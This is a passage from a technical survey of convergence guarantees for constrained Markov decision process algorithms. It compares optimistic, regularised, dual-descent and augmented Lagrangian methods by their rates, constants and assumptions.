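Every bilinear game whose allowed sets are polytopes (bounded sets with flat faces) satisfies the error bound. This follows from the shape of the duality gap, which is the total amount the two learners could gain by changing their choices separately. In the two-action problem with λ between 0 and 2, the gap is |p − 1/2| + |λ − 1|/2. In general, it is piecewise linear and zero only at solutions, so it rises away from them with some minimum slope. The argument doesn't require a unique solution. Convergence can be slower without flat faces. Wei and colleagues construct a bilinear game on a curved set in which the squared distance shrinks no faster than 1/t².

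The constant C must hold over the whole set, including its corners. In the two-action problem, the ratio of slope to distance is 1 in the interior but falls to 0.45 at p = 1 and λ = 0, because p cannot rise any further and only λ can usefully move. With that value and η = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a tenfold reduction every 11,700 steps, after an initial delay from the factor 64. Near the solution, a tenfold reduction actually takes 454 steps.

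Even without the error bound, Wei and colleagues prove that the average duality gap of the iterates is of order 1/√T on bounded sets. Each iterate's gap is non-negative, so errors in different rounds cannot cancel the way they can in the average-iterate guarantees for plain primal-dual methods.

### OPD: optimistic steps on occupancy measures

A CMDP becomes a bilinear game when the learner chooses an occupancy measure q instead of a policy. Ding and colleagues use this to define the optimistic primal-dual method, OPD. A valid q must satisfy the flow equations, and projecting onto the set of valid q would itself be a sizeable optimisation problem. OPD avoids it by giving each state's flow equation its own multiplier μ(s):

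L(q, λ, μ) = Σ_{s,a} q(s, a)[r(s, a) + λ(u(s, a) − (1 − γ)b)] + Σ_s μ(s)[ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s', a')q(s', a') − Σ_a q(s, a)].

The Slater condition bounds the multipliers, so q, λ and μ can each be restricted to a box, and projecting onto a box clips each number to its range. Since boxes are polytopes, the theorem of Wei and colleagues applies and gives a linear convergence rate, even if the CMDP has many optimal policies.

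The iterate q_t generally satisfies the flow equations only in the limit, so until then it is not the occupancy measure of any policy. The user obtains a policy by normalising q_t within each state, as with averaged occupancy measures. Normalising magnifies errors in states where q_t is small. To control these errors, Ding and colleagues assume that every state has a starting probability of at least ρ_min > 0 and impose a floor on the total weight of each state. Their corollary sets the floor at ρ_min/(1 − γ), which seems too high because a state that the agent leaves at once and never revisits has a total weight of only ρ(s), its starting probability. The proof uses only the floor ρ_min.

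### OPG-PD: optimistic steps on policies

OPD needs the transition probabilities in its updates and a table entry for every state-action pair. The main optimistic method of Ding and colleagues, optimistic policy gradient primal-dual (OPG-PD), updates policies directly. Let Q_t(s, a) be the action value from RPG-PD with τ = 0, and let v_t again be the constraint violation. Each round makes four updates:

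π_t(·|s) = P(π̂_t(·|s) + ηQ_{t−1}(s, ·)),

λ_t = P(λ̂_t + ηv_{t−1}),

π̂_{t+1}(·|s) = P(π̂_t(·|s) + ηQ_t(s, ·)),

λ̂_{t+1} = P(λ̂_t + ηv_t).

The method first computes π_t and λ_t as predictions, reusing the last round's values. It then evaluates π_t and uses the result to update the main pair (π̂, λ̂). P projects the policies onto the probability distributions over actions and the dual variables onto [0, 1/((1 − γ)ξ)].

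For a small enough step size, the convergence theorem gives

½ Σ_s d*(s)‖π̂_t(·|s) − π*(·|s)‖² + ½(λ̂_t − λ*)² ≤ (1 + C)^(−t),

where π* and λ* are the optimal policy and dual variable nearest to the current ones, and d*(s) is again an optimal policy's discounted visit frequency. The constant C here is specific to this theorem. The guarantee covers π̂_t, so that is the policy to deploy. Ding and colleagues state the resulting iteration complexity as log²(1/ε), but a geometric bound needs only log(1/ε) divided by C, and Lu and colleagues list the result in that form.

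Besides the Slater condition, the theorem makes two assumptions. One is that all optimal policies visit the states with the same frequencies, though they may differ in their actions. A robot with two equally good routes to its goal violates this. The proof relies on this assumption because it measures distance with the weights d*(s), which would be ambiguous if optimal policies visited states with different frequencies.

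The proof needs the other assumption, coverage, both to replace one policy's state weights with another's and to convert the error bound in the space of occupancy measures, where the Lagrangian is bilinear, into a bound on policies. The distance between policies can be up to 2√(|S||A|)/ρ_min times the distance between occupancy measures, where |S| is the number of states.

### How slow a linear rate can be

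Combining the definitions in the theorem gives, except in cases where C is already large,

C = 7η²(1 − γ)⁴c²ρ_min³ / (144κ²|S||A|(1 + 1/((1 − γ)ξ))²).

Here κ is the largest ratio between any policy's normalised visit frequency for a state and that state's starting probability. The constant c is the minimum slope in the error bound over occupancy measures. This bound requires the worst-case Lagrangian to worsen by at least c times the distance of λ or q from its optimal set.

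In the two-action problem, c = 1/2 and every other quantity is as favourable as it can be. With η = 0.1, which the theorem allows here, C is about 7 × 10^-6. The theorem then guarantees a tenfold reduction in distance every 680,000 steps, but a direct calculation gives about 910. (OPG-PD is slower than the plain optimistic method on this problem because its projection halves the step in p.)

Larger problems make the bound much weaker. With γ = 0.9 and two actions, the theorem allows a step size of at most 1/8,000, so the factor η²(1 − γ)⁴ alone is below 2 × 10^-12. The bound also weakens as the number of states grows. If the starting distribution is uniform and some policy can keep the agent in one state most of the time, then ρ_min is 1/|S|, κ is of order |S|, the permitted step size shrinks like 1/|S|, and C falls at least as fast as |S|^-8. The corresponding bound for the regularised method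 RPG-PD doesn't depend on the number of states.

Lu and colleagues describe the rate of OPG-PD as dependent on "potentially unbounded constants". The slope c shows how this can happen. Take the earlier version of the two-action problem in which the actions are nearly identical, with

L = 1/2 + ν(p − 1/2)(1 − λ).

The slope c is at most ν/2, which can be arbitrarily small even when the number of states, the number of actions and the discount factor are fixed. The unused third action from that example keeps the Slater margin at 0.4. Therefore, 1/C cannot be bounded in terms of these four quantities alone.

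The plain optimistic method actually converges as slowly as the bound suggests. In this problem it behaves as if its step size were ην, so with η = 0.1 and ν = 0.1 it needs about 46,000 steps for each tenfold reduction in error. But a small ν also limits the violation, which never exceeds ν/2, so an error tolerance ε of ν/2 is met without taking any steps. For any smaller ε, the factor 1/ν² is less than 1/(4ε²), so the total number of steps is at most of order ε^-2, up to a logarithm. This agrees with the uniform 1/√T rate, which is the best possible for optimistic gradient steps.

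Near-ties between policies have a similar effect. If one of the robot's two routes is better by only δ, the optimal visit frequencies are unique and the theorem applies. But the other route has a substantially different occupancy measure and is only δ worse, so c is at most of order δ. Breaking ties by perturbing the rewards therefore satisfies the uniqueness assumption but may leave a very weak bound.

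Ding and colleagues point out that a theorem by Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) for convex-concave problems also covers the occupancy formulation that OPD uses, and gives the optimal rate without an instance-dependent constant such as c. OPG-PD has no comparable uniform theorem, because its Lagrangian is not concave in the policy.

### ReLOAD

At about the same time, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) introduced another optimistic method for CMDPs, ReLOAD ("reinforcement learning with optimistic ascent-descent"). They prove last-iterate convergence but don't give a rate. Lu and colleagues list the theorem as applying to problems with several constraints and not needing a coverage assumption.

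According to Ding and colleagues, ReLOAD's convergence result applies to the version that updates occupancy measures and projects them onto the set of valid ones. They list no iteration complexity for the version that updates policies, which is closer to what practitioners run. The occupancy-measure version also lacks a rate, but since rates for bilinear games carry over easily to occupancy measures, this is probably a gap in the stated theorem and not a sign of slow convergence.

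The policy version is harder to analyse, partly because it uses multiplicative weights instead of projected gradient steps. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converge in constrained min-max problems. In their proof, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the solution falls at every step until the iterate is close, and from there the update is a contraction. Wei and colleagues note that this proof gives no explicit rate and needs an exponentially small step size. They prove a linear rate for matrix games with a constant step size, but only if the equilibrium is unique, and the constants again depend on the game. The counterexamples for algorithms that do not forget old payoffs rule out a rate common to all games.

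Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of optimistic update on a random game with 32 actions per player. Both converged linearly, and projected gradient steps were generally faster. None of these results accounts for how state visits change with the policy in a CMDP with a longer horizon.

### Compared with regularisation

| Method | What it updates | Limit | Steps for accuracy ε | Assumptions beyond Slater |
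|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | Policy | Biased by τ | ε^-6, or ε^-4 with the sharper conversion | None |
| OPD | Occupancy measure | Exact | log(1/ε), times an instance-dependent constant | Coverage, to recover a policy |
| OPG-PD | Policy | Exact | log(1/ε), times an instance-dependent constant | Coverage and unique optimal visit frequencies |
| ReLOAD | Occupancy measure | Exact | No stated rate | No coverage needed |

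Once an optimistic method is in its linear phase, each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps. For RPG-PD, each further digit multiplies the bound by a million, or by 10,000 with the sharper conversion. OPG-PD therefore has the smaller bound on any fixed CMDP that satisfies its assumptions, once ε is small enough. At moderate accuracy in a problem with hundreds of states, however, the factor of |S|^8 in OPG-PD's bound can easily make it the larger of the two.

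The unknown constant matters less when exact values are available, because the user doesn't need to predict the stopping time. Evaluating π̂_t gives its reward and violation. Solving one ordinary Markov decision process with the signal r + λ̂_t u gives max_π L(π, λ̂_t), an upper bound on the optimal reward V_r(π*). If the violation is small and the reward is close to the upper bound, the user can stop with a verified ε-optimal policy. The same check works for RPG-PD, but if it fails because of the bias, the user has to start another run with a smaller τ, whereas an optimistic run can continue.

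## Convergence proofs with exact values: dual descent and augmented Lagrangian methods

The upper bound max_π L(π, λ) in that stopping check is the value of the dual function, D(λ). Dual descent methods minimise D directly. At each λ, they find a policy that maximises L(π, λ), or nearly does, then move λ in a direction that lowers D. D is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, and it has only one variable per constraint, so often one or two in total. Finding a good λ is therefore the easier step, and the proofs mostly concern how to get a good policy from it.

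### How entropy smooths the dual function

Without entropy, D is piecewise linear because, at each λ, one of finitely many deterministic policies is best. It has a kink where two policies with different utilities are both best. If the constraint forces the optimal policy to randomise, λ* lies at a kink, as it does in the two-action problem.

Adding the entropy term τh(π) to the Lagrangian breaks the ties. The best policy at λ then satisfies

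π_λ(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_λ(s, a)/τ),

where Q_λ is the policy's own action value, entropy included. This policy is unique in every state the agent can reach. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result on maxima of functions, the smoothed dual function D_τ then has a derivative at every λ, equal to V_u(π_λ) − b. A gradient step on D_τ is thus the familiar dual update.

In the two-action problem, the log-odds of A under the best policy are (1 − λ)/τ. As λ passes 1, p falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0. The minimum of D_τ is at λ = 1, where p = 1/2, so the entropy causes no bias in this problem. The slope of D_τ changes at a rate of at most 1/(4τ), so a step size of 4τ is safe. With τ = 0.1 and a starting value of λ = 0, the best policy has p = 0.503 after six updates of λ, and after seven p is within one millionth of 1/2. With the same kind of update but no entropy, the best-response learner jumped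 between the two extremes forever.

Ying, Ding and Lavaei proved this smoothness for CMDPs in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021). They showed that moving away from π_λ lowers the regularised Lagrangian at least in proportion to the squared distance moved. They weight all states equally when measuring this distance, so the proof requires every policy to visit every state with frequency at least d > 0. The coverage assumption ensures this, but the smoothness constant then includes a factor of 1/d.

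Lu and colleagues remove the coverage assumption by following the action values instead. For one constraint, the argument has three steps:

- Changing λ by x changes the reward signal by at most x, and the best action values by at most x/(1 − γ).
- The exponential formula turns this into a total change of at most x/(τ(1 − γ)) in the action probabilities of each state.
- The performance-difference lemma turns that into a change of at most x/(τ(1 − γ)³) in utility.

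The first two bounds hold in every state, however rarely the agent visits it. With m constraints, the gradient of D_τ changes at a rate of at most G = m/(τ(1 − γ)³).

### From a good λ to a good policy

A small error in λ can still produce a poor policy. In the two-action problem, an error of x in λ shifts p by about x/(4τ), so a smaller τ requires a more accurate λ.

The general conversion starts from a λ whose dual value D_τ(λ) is within Δ of the minimum. Let π*_τ be the best feasible policy with the entropy bonus. By the saddle-point property, π_λ beats π*_τ by at most Δ in the regularised Lagrangian at λ. This difference equals τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π*_τ to π_λ, weighted by how often π*_τ visits each state. Pinsker's inequality and the performance-difference lemma then give

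|V(π*_τ) − V(π_λ)| ≤ √(2Δ/τ)/(1 − γ)^(3/2)

for the reward and for every utility. Ying and colleagues' version has the same square root but again relies on coverage.

Since π*_τ satisfies the constraints and loses at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) in reward, π_λ is ε-optimal if τ is of order ε and Δ is of order ε³. How much computation this takes depends on how fast a method can reduce the dual gap to ε³.

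### Nested loops: acceleration, bisection and cutting planes

Ying and colleagues use two loops. The inner loop runs the entropy-regularised natural policy gradient at a fixed λ. With step size (1 − γ)/τ, each step takes the simple form

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_k(s, a)/τ),

and the error shrinks by a factor of about γ, so on the order of log(1/δ)/(1 − γ) steps give accuracy δ. The outer loop applies Nesterov acceleration, which evaluates each gradient slightly ahead of the current λ, in the direction of the last move. After T outer steps the dual gap is of order 1/(τT²). Setting this to ε³ with τ of order ε gives T of order ε^-2. Acceleration also magnifies gradient errors, adding a term of order T²δ², but a few more inner steps make δ small enough. If the user wants the entropy-regularised problem solved for its own sake, with a fixed τ, the bound improves to ε^-1.

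With a single constraint, bisection is much faster. The sign of the violation at π_λ shows whether λ is too low or too high, so each inner solve halves the interval that contains the minimum. Ying and colleagues prove a bound of log²(1/ε), with one logarithm for the halvings and one for the inner solves, though Lu and colleagues list it as log(1/ε). The bound depends on the entropy weight τ only through logarithms, so a very small τ adds little computation. In the two-action problem with τ = 0.1, about a dozen halvings of the interval [0, 2] bring p within 0.001 of 1/2.

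*Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to several constraints with Vaidya's cutting-plane method. The method keeps a polytope that contains the best λ and uses the gradient at a central point to discard the part on one side of a plane through or near that point. Polytopes shrink more slowly in higher dimensions, so the number of outer steps grows with m, but it depends on ε only logarithmically. The paper sets τ to the cube root of the dual accuracy Δ, which balances the error √(Δ/τ) against the bias τ. Δ must then be the cube of the target accuracy, which only triples the logarithm in the number of outer steps.

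The bound's weakness is its constant factor 1/ζ, where ζ is a parameter of Vaidya's method. The theory requires ζ to be at most about 10^-7, though Gladin and colleagues say that 0.1 usually works in practice. They calculate that, ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound is better than PMD-PD's average-iterate bound when ε is below about ζ/(1 − γ)², which is 10^-5 for γ = 0.9 and ζ = 10^-7.

This theorem assumes the Slater condition and uniform ergodicity, not the coverage condition that Lu and colleagues list for it. Uniform ergodicity means that, under the best policy for any λ, the distribution of states approaches the same long-run distribution from every start. A problem with two absorbing states, such as "goal reached" and "crashed", violates this. The theorem also assumes that the best regularised policy is unique. Taken literally, uniqueness means that the agent can reach every state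 from ρ, which is weaker than giving every state positive initial probability.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Entropy makes the best policy unique but biases the result. An augmented Lagrangian instead adds a quadratic penalty on the constraint, a classical technique in constrained optimisation. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this technique to CMDPs. The paper appeared a few months before the same group's paper on dual descent.

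Write x = V_u(π) − b for the slack and β for the penalty weight. With one constraint, the augmented Lagrangian is

L^β(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λx − (β/2)x² if x < λ/β, and V_r(π) + λ²/(2β) otherwise.

The second case applies when the policy satisfies the constraint by a wide margin, and it leaves only the reward to maximise. Differentiating shows that the policy learner in effect maximises r + wu, with

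w = max(λ + βv, 0),

where v = −x is the violation of the current policy. With an ordinary Lagrangian the weight on u stays fixed during the inner solve. Here it rises as soon as the policy drifts into violation.

In the two-action problem, the maximiser is p = 1/2 + (1 − λ)/β, clipped to [0, 1]. When λ = 1, this maximiser is 1/2, whereas every p maximises the ordinary Lagrangian.

The same repair works in any CMDP with an optimal multiplier λ*. The augmented Lagrangian at λ* is the largest value, over z ≥ 0, of

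L(π, λ*) − λ*z − (β/2)(x − z)².

Since L(π, λ*) never exceeds V_r(π*), a policy can reach V_r(π*) only if x = z and λ*z = 0. Such a policy satisfies the constraint and has the optimal reward. There may be several maximisers, but all solve the CMDP, so no entropy term is needed.

After each inner solve, the method moves λ halfway to the final weight w. With β = 10 and λ starting at 0, the first three policies in the two-action problem have p = 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525, and the violation continues to halve. The update keeps λ non-negative by itself, and the user need not supply an upper limit for λ or a Slater margin. A larger β makes early policies safer but the inner problem harder to solve.

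The inner problem is harder than an ordinary Markov decision process because its reward r + wu changes with the policy, and the standard Bellman equation requires a fixed reward. Lu and colleagues solve it with projected Q-ascent, which adds a multiple of the current action values to the action probabilities in each state and projects the result back onto valid probabilities. They prove that the error after K inner steps is of order 1/K. The proof assumes coverage, and the constant in the error bound grows like 1/ρ_min², where ρ_min is the smallest initial probability of any state, so 100 equally likely starting states give a factor of 10,000.

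For the outer loop, they prove an error of order 1/√T, provided that the inner solve at step t is accurate to order 1/t². An ε-optimal policy then takes on the order of ε^-2 outer steps. Step t needs on the order of t² inner steps, so the total over T outer steps is of order T³, or ε^-6 gradient evaluations. The outer proof uses occupancy measures and does not itself need coverage. The total is no better than the original bound for RPG-PD, though it covers several constraints. An earlier augmented Lagrangian method by Müller and others solves each inner problem by dynamic programming, which Lu and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for large problems.

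### Forgetting old errors

In their dual descent paper, Lu and colleagues replace acceleration with plain gradient steps on λ:

λ_{t+1} = P((1 − βμ)λ_t + βv_t).

From here on, β is the dual step size, v_t is the constraint violation of the approximately best policy π_t, and μ is the weight of a λ² term. P is again the projection onto a bounded range. Because π_t is only approximately best, the gradient has an error δ_t, and μ determines how these errors accumulate.

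With μ = 0, the proof bounds the dual gap at the average of the λ_t by a term of order 1/(βT) plus a multiple of the average error. The step size β can be at most 1/G, which is of order τ. If τ is of order ε, reaching a gap of ε³ therefore takes on the order of ε^-4 outer steps.

With μ > 0, the dual function has a curvature of at least μ, and the last λ converges without averaging:

‖λ_T − λ*_{τ,μ}‖ ≤ exp(−βμT/2)‖λ*_{τ,μ}‖ + β Σ_t (1 − βμ/2)^(T−t−1) δ_t,

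where λ*_{τ,μ} minimises the regularised dual function. Old errors now fade geometrically. With β = μ = 0.1, an error loses half its weight every 138 steps. If no δ_t exceeds δ, the whole sum is at most 2δ/μ, however long the run.

As in RPG-PD, the λ² term leaves a constraint violation of order μ in the limit. Lu and colleagues show that the policy π_λ has a reward gap of order G‖λ − λ*_{τ,μ}‖ + τ and a violation of order G‖λ − λ*_{τ,μ}‖ + μ. With τ, μ and β all of order ε, the method needs about 1/(βμ) = ε^-2 outer steps, each taking order log(1/ε) inner steps. This matches Ying and colleagues' accelerated rate without acceleration or a coverage assumption.

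That rate is probably not the best possible for nested loops. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) proves a bound of order ε^-1 under uniform ergodicity for AR-CPO, a method that combines both regularisers with acceleration. According to Gladin and colleagues, AR-CPO can formally recover its final policy only by computing occupancy measures. Applying Lu and colleagues' conversion to the policy π_λ at AR-CPO's last λ appears to give the same ε^-1 rate directly.

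### One inner step at a time

Solving the inner problem almost exactly for every λ is wasteful, because each dual update changes λ only slightly, by at most O(β), and so the best policy also changes only a little. If the inner loop starts from the previous policy, even one step may be enough to stay close to the best policy for the current λ. With one inner step per dual update, dual descent becomes a single-loop primal-dual method.

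Lu and colleagues measure how far the policy lags behind with a quantity Φ_t. It adds the largest error in the action values, divided by 1 − γ, to τ/4 times the largest error in the log-probabilities, both relative to the best policy for λ_t. With K inner steps per update,

Φ_{t+1} ≤ ((1 + γ)γ^(K−1)/2) · (Φ_t + 2m‖λ_{t+1} − λ_t‖_∞/(1 − γ)²).

The last term is the drift, which is how far the target has moved. For γ = 0.9 and K = 1, the leading factor is 0.95, so if the drift is constant, the lag settles at no more than 19 times the drift. With ten inner steps, the figure is 0.58.

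The ε^-5 rate follows by tracing the effect of β through the bounds:

- The drift, and with it Φ_t, is of order β.
- The gradient error is of order Φ_t/τ, or β/τ.
- The error in λ is 1/μ times larger, or β/(τμ).
- The policy's error is G times larger again, or β/(τ²μ).

With τ and μ of order ε, the last line is β/ε³, so β must be of order ε⁴. The method then needs 1/(βμ) = ε^-5 steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

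A second analysis gives a better exponent by using the fact that value is flat near its maximum. If the log-probabilities of a policy are off by at most E, its regularised value falls short of the best by only about τE². The next policy depends on the current one only through Q/τ, so τ cancels and the new error is of order E². Including the drift and K inner steps, Lu and colleagues prove

E_{t+1} ≤ (γ/(1 − γ))^(2^K − 1) · (2√m‖λ_{t+1} − λ_t‖/(τ(1 − γ)) + E_t)^(2^K).

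This bound helps only if the policy starts close to its target. For example, with γ = 0.9, K = 1 and a constant drift term of 0.01, the bound falls to about 0.0011 if E starts below 0.09, but grows without limit if E starts higher. Cutting the drift to 0.001 lowers the final value about 120-fold. The method therefore runs about log(1/ε) inner steps at λ = 0 as a warm start before the first dual update.

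After the warm start, E_t stays at order (β/τ)^(2^K). The policy's error is then at most of order (β/ε)^(2^K)/ε², so β can be of order ε^(1 + 3/2^K) while the error stays below ε. For any fixed K, the number of gradient evaluations is of order ε^-(2 + 3/2^K), up to logarithmic factors. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Inner steps K | Exponent | Dual updates for ε = 0.01 | Inner steps in total |
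|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 316,000 | 632,000 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 56,000 | 169,000 |
| Full solve | 2 | 10,000 | 10,000, times a logarithm |

Under these bounds, a second inner step cuts the total work about 16-fold. Without the λ² term, each exponent rises by 2, to 4 with a full solve, 7 with one inner step from any start, and 4 + 3/2^K after a warm start.

The constants are large here too. With one constraint, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the drift term is 200 times the change in λ, and the violation can be as large as 10. Guaranteeing a drift term of at most 0.01 therefore requires a step size β of about 5 × 10^-6. But the proof assumes this worst-case drift at every step, whereas the actual drift shrinks to zero as λ converges. The method can therefore converge to its regularised solution, and the gap between 3.5 and 2 may be partly due to the proof. In a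 problem with only one state, there is no lag, because a single inner step gives the exact best policy.

### What counts as the last iterate

The papers apply the term "last iterate" to different outputs. The augmented Lagrangian method returns the last policy of its outer loop. Ying and colleagues run the inner solver once more at the final λ, starting from the latest policy. Gladin and colleagues choose the visited λ with the lowest dual value and run the solver again there. Lu and colleagues' dual descent algorithm restarts from the initial policy and runs about log(1/ε) inner steps at the final λ, which is an average if μ = 0.

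Earlier methods return "the policies from subroutines", which Ding and colleagues consider less convenient than the last policy of RPG-PD or OPG-PD. They also object to nested-loop methods, which they call two-time-scale methods. In such methods one variable moves much faster than the other, and they are hard to tune. Using one inner step removes the nested loop but keeps the two time scales. In Lu and colleagues' ε^-3.5 theorem, the policy's step size is of order 1/ε and the dual step size is of order ε^2.5.

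The policy comes from a subroutine, but this matters little to a user who trains in a simulator and deploys the result. It is still one policy with a bound on its own reward gap and violation, and the final run adds only a logarithmic number of steps. Averaging λ also avoids the problems of averaging policies. It takes one running average of m numbers, convexity guarantees that the average has a low dual value, and entropy then makes the policy for that average unique.

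The objection matters more if the intermediate policies act in a real environment, because a theorem about the final run does not cover them. For μ > 0, however, Lu and colleagues' estimates seem to cover them. After a warm start, E_t is of order ε³ in every round, so once λ_t is close to its limit, π_t should be about as good as the policy from the final run. With μ = 0 and a full inner solve, averaging λ also looks unnecessary, since accurate gradient steps of this size lower a smooth convex function at every step. With μ = 0 and only one inner step, the gradient errors are larger and could add up over a long run, so the proof needs the average.

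### Exact tabular rates compared

The bounds below count policy-gradient evaluations with exact values. Polynomial bounds omit logarithmic factors. All the results assume the Slater condition except the augmented Lagrangian theorem, which does not list it as an assumption. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2024 bound by Montenegro and others of order ε^-2, which assumes coverage and has constants that may be unbounded.

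| Method | Evaluations | Loops | Constraints | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated dual descent, Ying and colleagues | ε^-2 | Nested | Several | Coverage |
| Bisection, Ying and colleagues | log²(1/ε) | Nested | One | Coverage |
| Cutting planes, Gladin and colleagues | m log²(1/ε), with a large constant | Nested | Several, but few | Uniform ergodicity, unique regularised policy |
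| Augmented Lagrangian, Lu and colleagues | ε^-6 | Nested | Several | Coverage |
| Dual descent with a full inner solve, Lu and colleagues | ε^-2 | Nested | Several | None |
| Dual descent with K inner steps and a warm start, Lu and colleagues | ε^-(2 + 3/2^K) | Single if K = 1 | Several | None |
| Dual descent with one inner step from any start, Lu and colleagues | ε^-5 | Single | Several | None |
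| RPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | ε^-6 | Single | One | None |
| Regularised primal-dual, Müller and colleagues | ε^-10 | Single | Several | Finite horizon |
| Regularised primal-dual, Tran and colleagues, with exact values | ε^-4 | Single | Several | Finite horizon |
| OPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | log(1/ε), times an instance-dependent constant | Single | One | Coverage, unique optimal visit frequencies |

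## Guarantees for policies with function approximation

The methods described so far store a separate set of action probabilities for each state. That becomes impossible when the states are camera images or long vectors of sensor readings. The usual remedy is a policy π_θ with d adjustable parameters, where d is far smaller than the number of state-action pairs. A neural network is one example. Several last-iterate theorems cover a simpler kind, the log-linear policy

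π_θ(a|s) ∝ exp(θ · φ(s, a)),

where φ(s, a) is a fixed list of d features of the state and action. States with similar features get similar action probabilities, including states that never occurred in training. If every state-action pair has a feature of its own, the log-linear policy is the tabular softmax policy again.

### What a smaller policy class gives up

A natural policy gradient step adds a multiple of the action values Q(s, a) to the log-probabilities. If Q is not a linear function of the features, the new policy is usually not log-linear, so the algorithm substitutes a nearby log-linear policy. The approximation bias is the part of the resulting error that remains even with perfect data and unlimited computation.

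A restricted class can also lose strong duality. In the earlier two-step problem, the agent earns a reward of 1 only by taking action A twice. Add the requirement that at least half of all actions be B on average. The best policy tosses a fair coin at the start and then repeats the chosen action, for a reward of 1/2. Now suppose the features are the same in every state, so the policy picks A with the same probability p each time. Its reward is p², and the constraint requires p ≤ 1/2, so the best feasible reward is 1/4. The Lagrangian is

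L = p² + λ(1/2 − p).

This is convex in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. The dual function is the larger of λ/2 and 1 − λ/2, with a minimum of 1/2 at λ = 1, so the gap between the primal and dual optimal values is 1/4. At λ = 1, the constrained optimum p = 1/2 minimizes L instead of maximizing it. The problem therefore has no saddle point for a primal-dual method to converge to.

With an augmented Lagrangian whose penalty weight β is above 2, p = 1/2 is the only maximiser at λ = 1. An entropy term with weight τ above 1/4 has the same effect, but the theorems let τ shrink with ε.

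### How bias enters the contraction

Ding and colleagues extend RPG-PD to log-linear policies using compatible function approximation. At each step, the algorithm fits a linear function w · φ(s, a) to the current action values by least squares, then adds ηw to the policy parameters θ. The new policy is also log-linear, apart from a projection that keeps all probabilities above a small floor. If the linear fit is perfect, the step is the same as in the tabular case.

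The fit has two sources of error. The statistical error ε_stat comes from solving the regression with limited data. The bias ε_bias is the mean squared error of the best linear fit, measured in the states that the optimal policy visits, with actions drawn uniformly. The fit must be accurate in those states because the proof weights its distance measure Φ_t by how often the optimal policy visits each state.

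An error e in each step changes the contraction inequality to

Φ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)Φ_t + Cη² + ηe.

The errors accumulate until the contraction balances them, which leaves a term e/τ in the bound. In the theorem of Ding and colleagues this term is

(2/τ)(√(|A|ε_bias) + √(|A|κε_stat)),

where κ compares the feature combinations in the regression data with those in the optimal policy's states. For a value error of order ε, Φ_t has to be of order ε². With τ of order ε², √ε_bias must then be of order ε⁴, and ε_bias of order ε⁸. Under this condition the method keeps its bound of ε^-6 policy updates.

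For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the condition limits the mean squared error to 10^-8, or the typical error in a fitted value to 10^-4. The constants make the limit stricter. With γ = 0.9, two actions and τ = 0.01, the bias term alone keeps the value error within 0.1 only if the typical error is below about 2 × 10^-8. Action values in such a problem can reach 10 from the reward alone, so the features would have to reproduce them to almost nine digits.

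Much of this demand probably comes from the proof, which bounds the distance to the regularised optimum before it bounds any values. Suppose instead that the iterates settle at some policy π and some λ, with λ below its upper limit and all probabilities above the floor. The dual update leaves λ unchanged only if the violation is at most τλ. This is true however poor the fit, provided the algorithm evaluates V_u exactly. The policy update leaves π unchanged only if, in each state, the fitted values of all actions are equal. If no fitted value is off by more than e, the true values differ by at most 2e, and the performance-difference lemma gives a reward gap of at most

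(τ log|A| + 2e)/(1 − γ).

Here nothing divides e by τ. However, the theorem doesn't show that the iterates settle when the fit is imperfect.

The theorem compares the iterates with the best policy of any kind and does not assume strong duality within the policy class. Ding and colleagues count any duality gap as part of the approximation error. In the example with the shared probability p, that error is so large that the bound is uninformative.

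The theorem also requires κ to be finite. This is a form of coverage assumption, because κ is infinite if the optimal policy's states involve a combination of features that never appears in the regression data. Lu and colleagues list the theorem as free of the coverage assumption, which is correct only for coverage of the starting states.

### PDR-ANPG

*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) covers general differentiable policy classes, including neural networks under some conditions. Its method, PDR-ANPG (primal-dual regularised accelerated natural policy gradient), uses the same regularised Lagrangian as RPG-PD, with one constraint. The regression uses the score ∇log π_θ(a|s) instead of the features. The score is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of action a fastest.

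One reason the method gets a better rate than RPG-PD is a sharper conversion from the regularised problem to the original one. With λ_max set to 4/((1 − γ)ξ), four times the Slater bound on λ*, Mondal and Aggarwal show that the regularised optimum violates the constraint by at most order τ. They can therefore take τ of order ε, as Tran and colleagues later did for several constraints. This reduces the number of policy updates to 1/(ε²τ²) = ε^-4 and raises the tolerated bias to order ε⁶.

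The other reason is that sampling errors that average to zero enter the contraction only through their square, multiplied by η², whereas a systematic error enters multiplied by η. PDR-ANPG solves each regression by accelerated stochastic gradient descent, which on average follows the path it would take with exact gradients, so the systematic part of its error falls exponentially with the number of steps. About log(1/ε) steps per policy update are therefore enough, for a total of order ε^-4 samples, up to logarithms. In inexact RPG-PD, reducing ε_stat to ε⁸ at the rate 1/K would take ε^-8 regression steps for each of ε^-6 policy updates, or ε^-14 steps in all. Mondal and Aggarwal's comparison lists ε^-6 as RPG-PD's sample complexity, but Ding and colleagues' ε^-6 counts policy updates.

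The entropy term complicates sampling because −log π(a|s) has no upper limit. PDR-ANPG samples a state, estimates the value of every action there, and averages these estimates, weighting each by the action's exact probability. Rare actions get little weight, so the noise stays bounded. But the agent has to return to the same state once for each action, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible on a physical robot.

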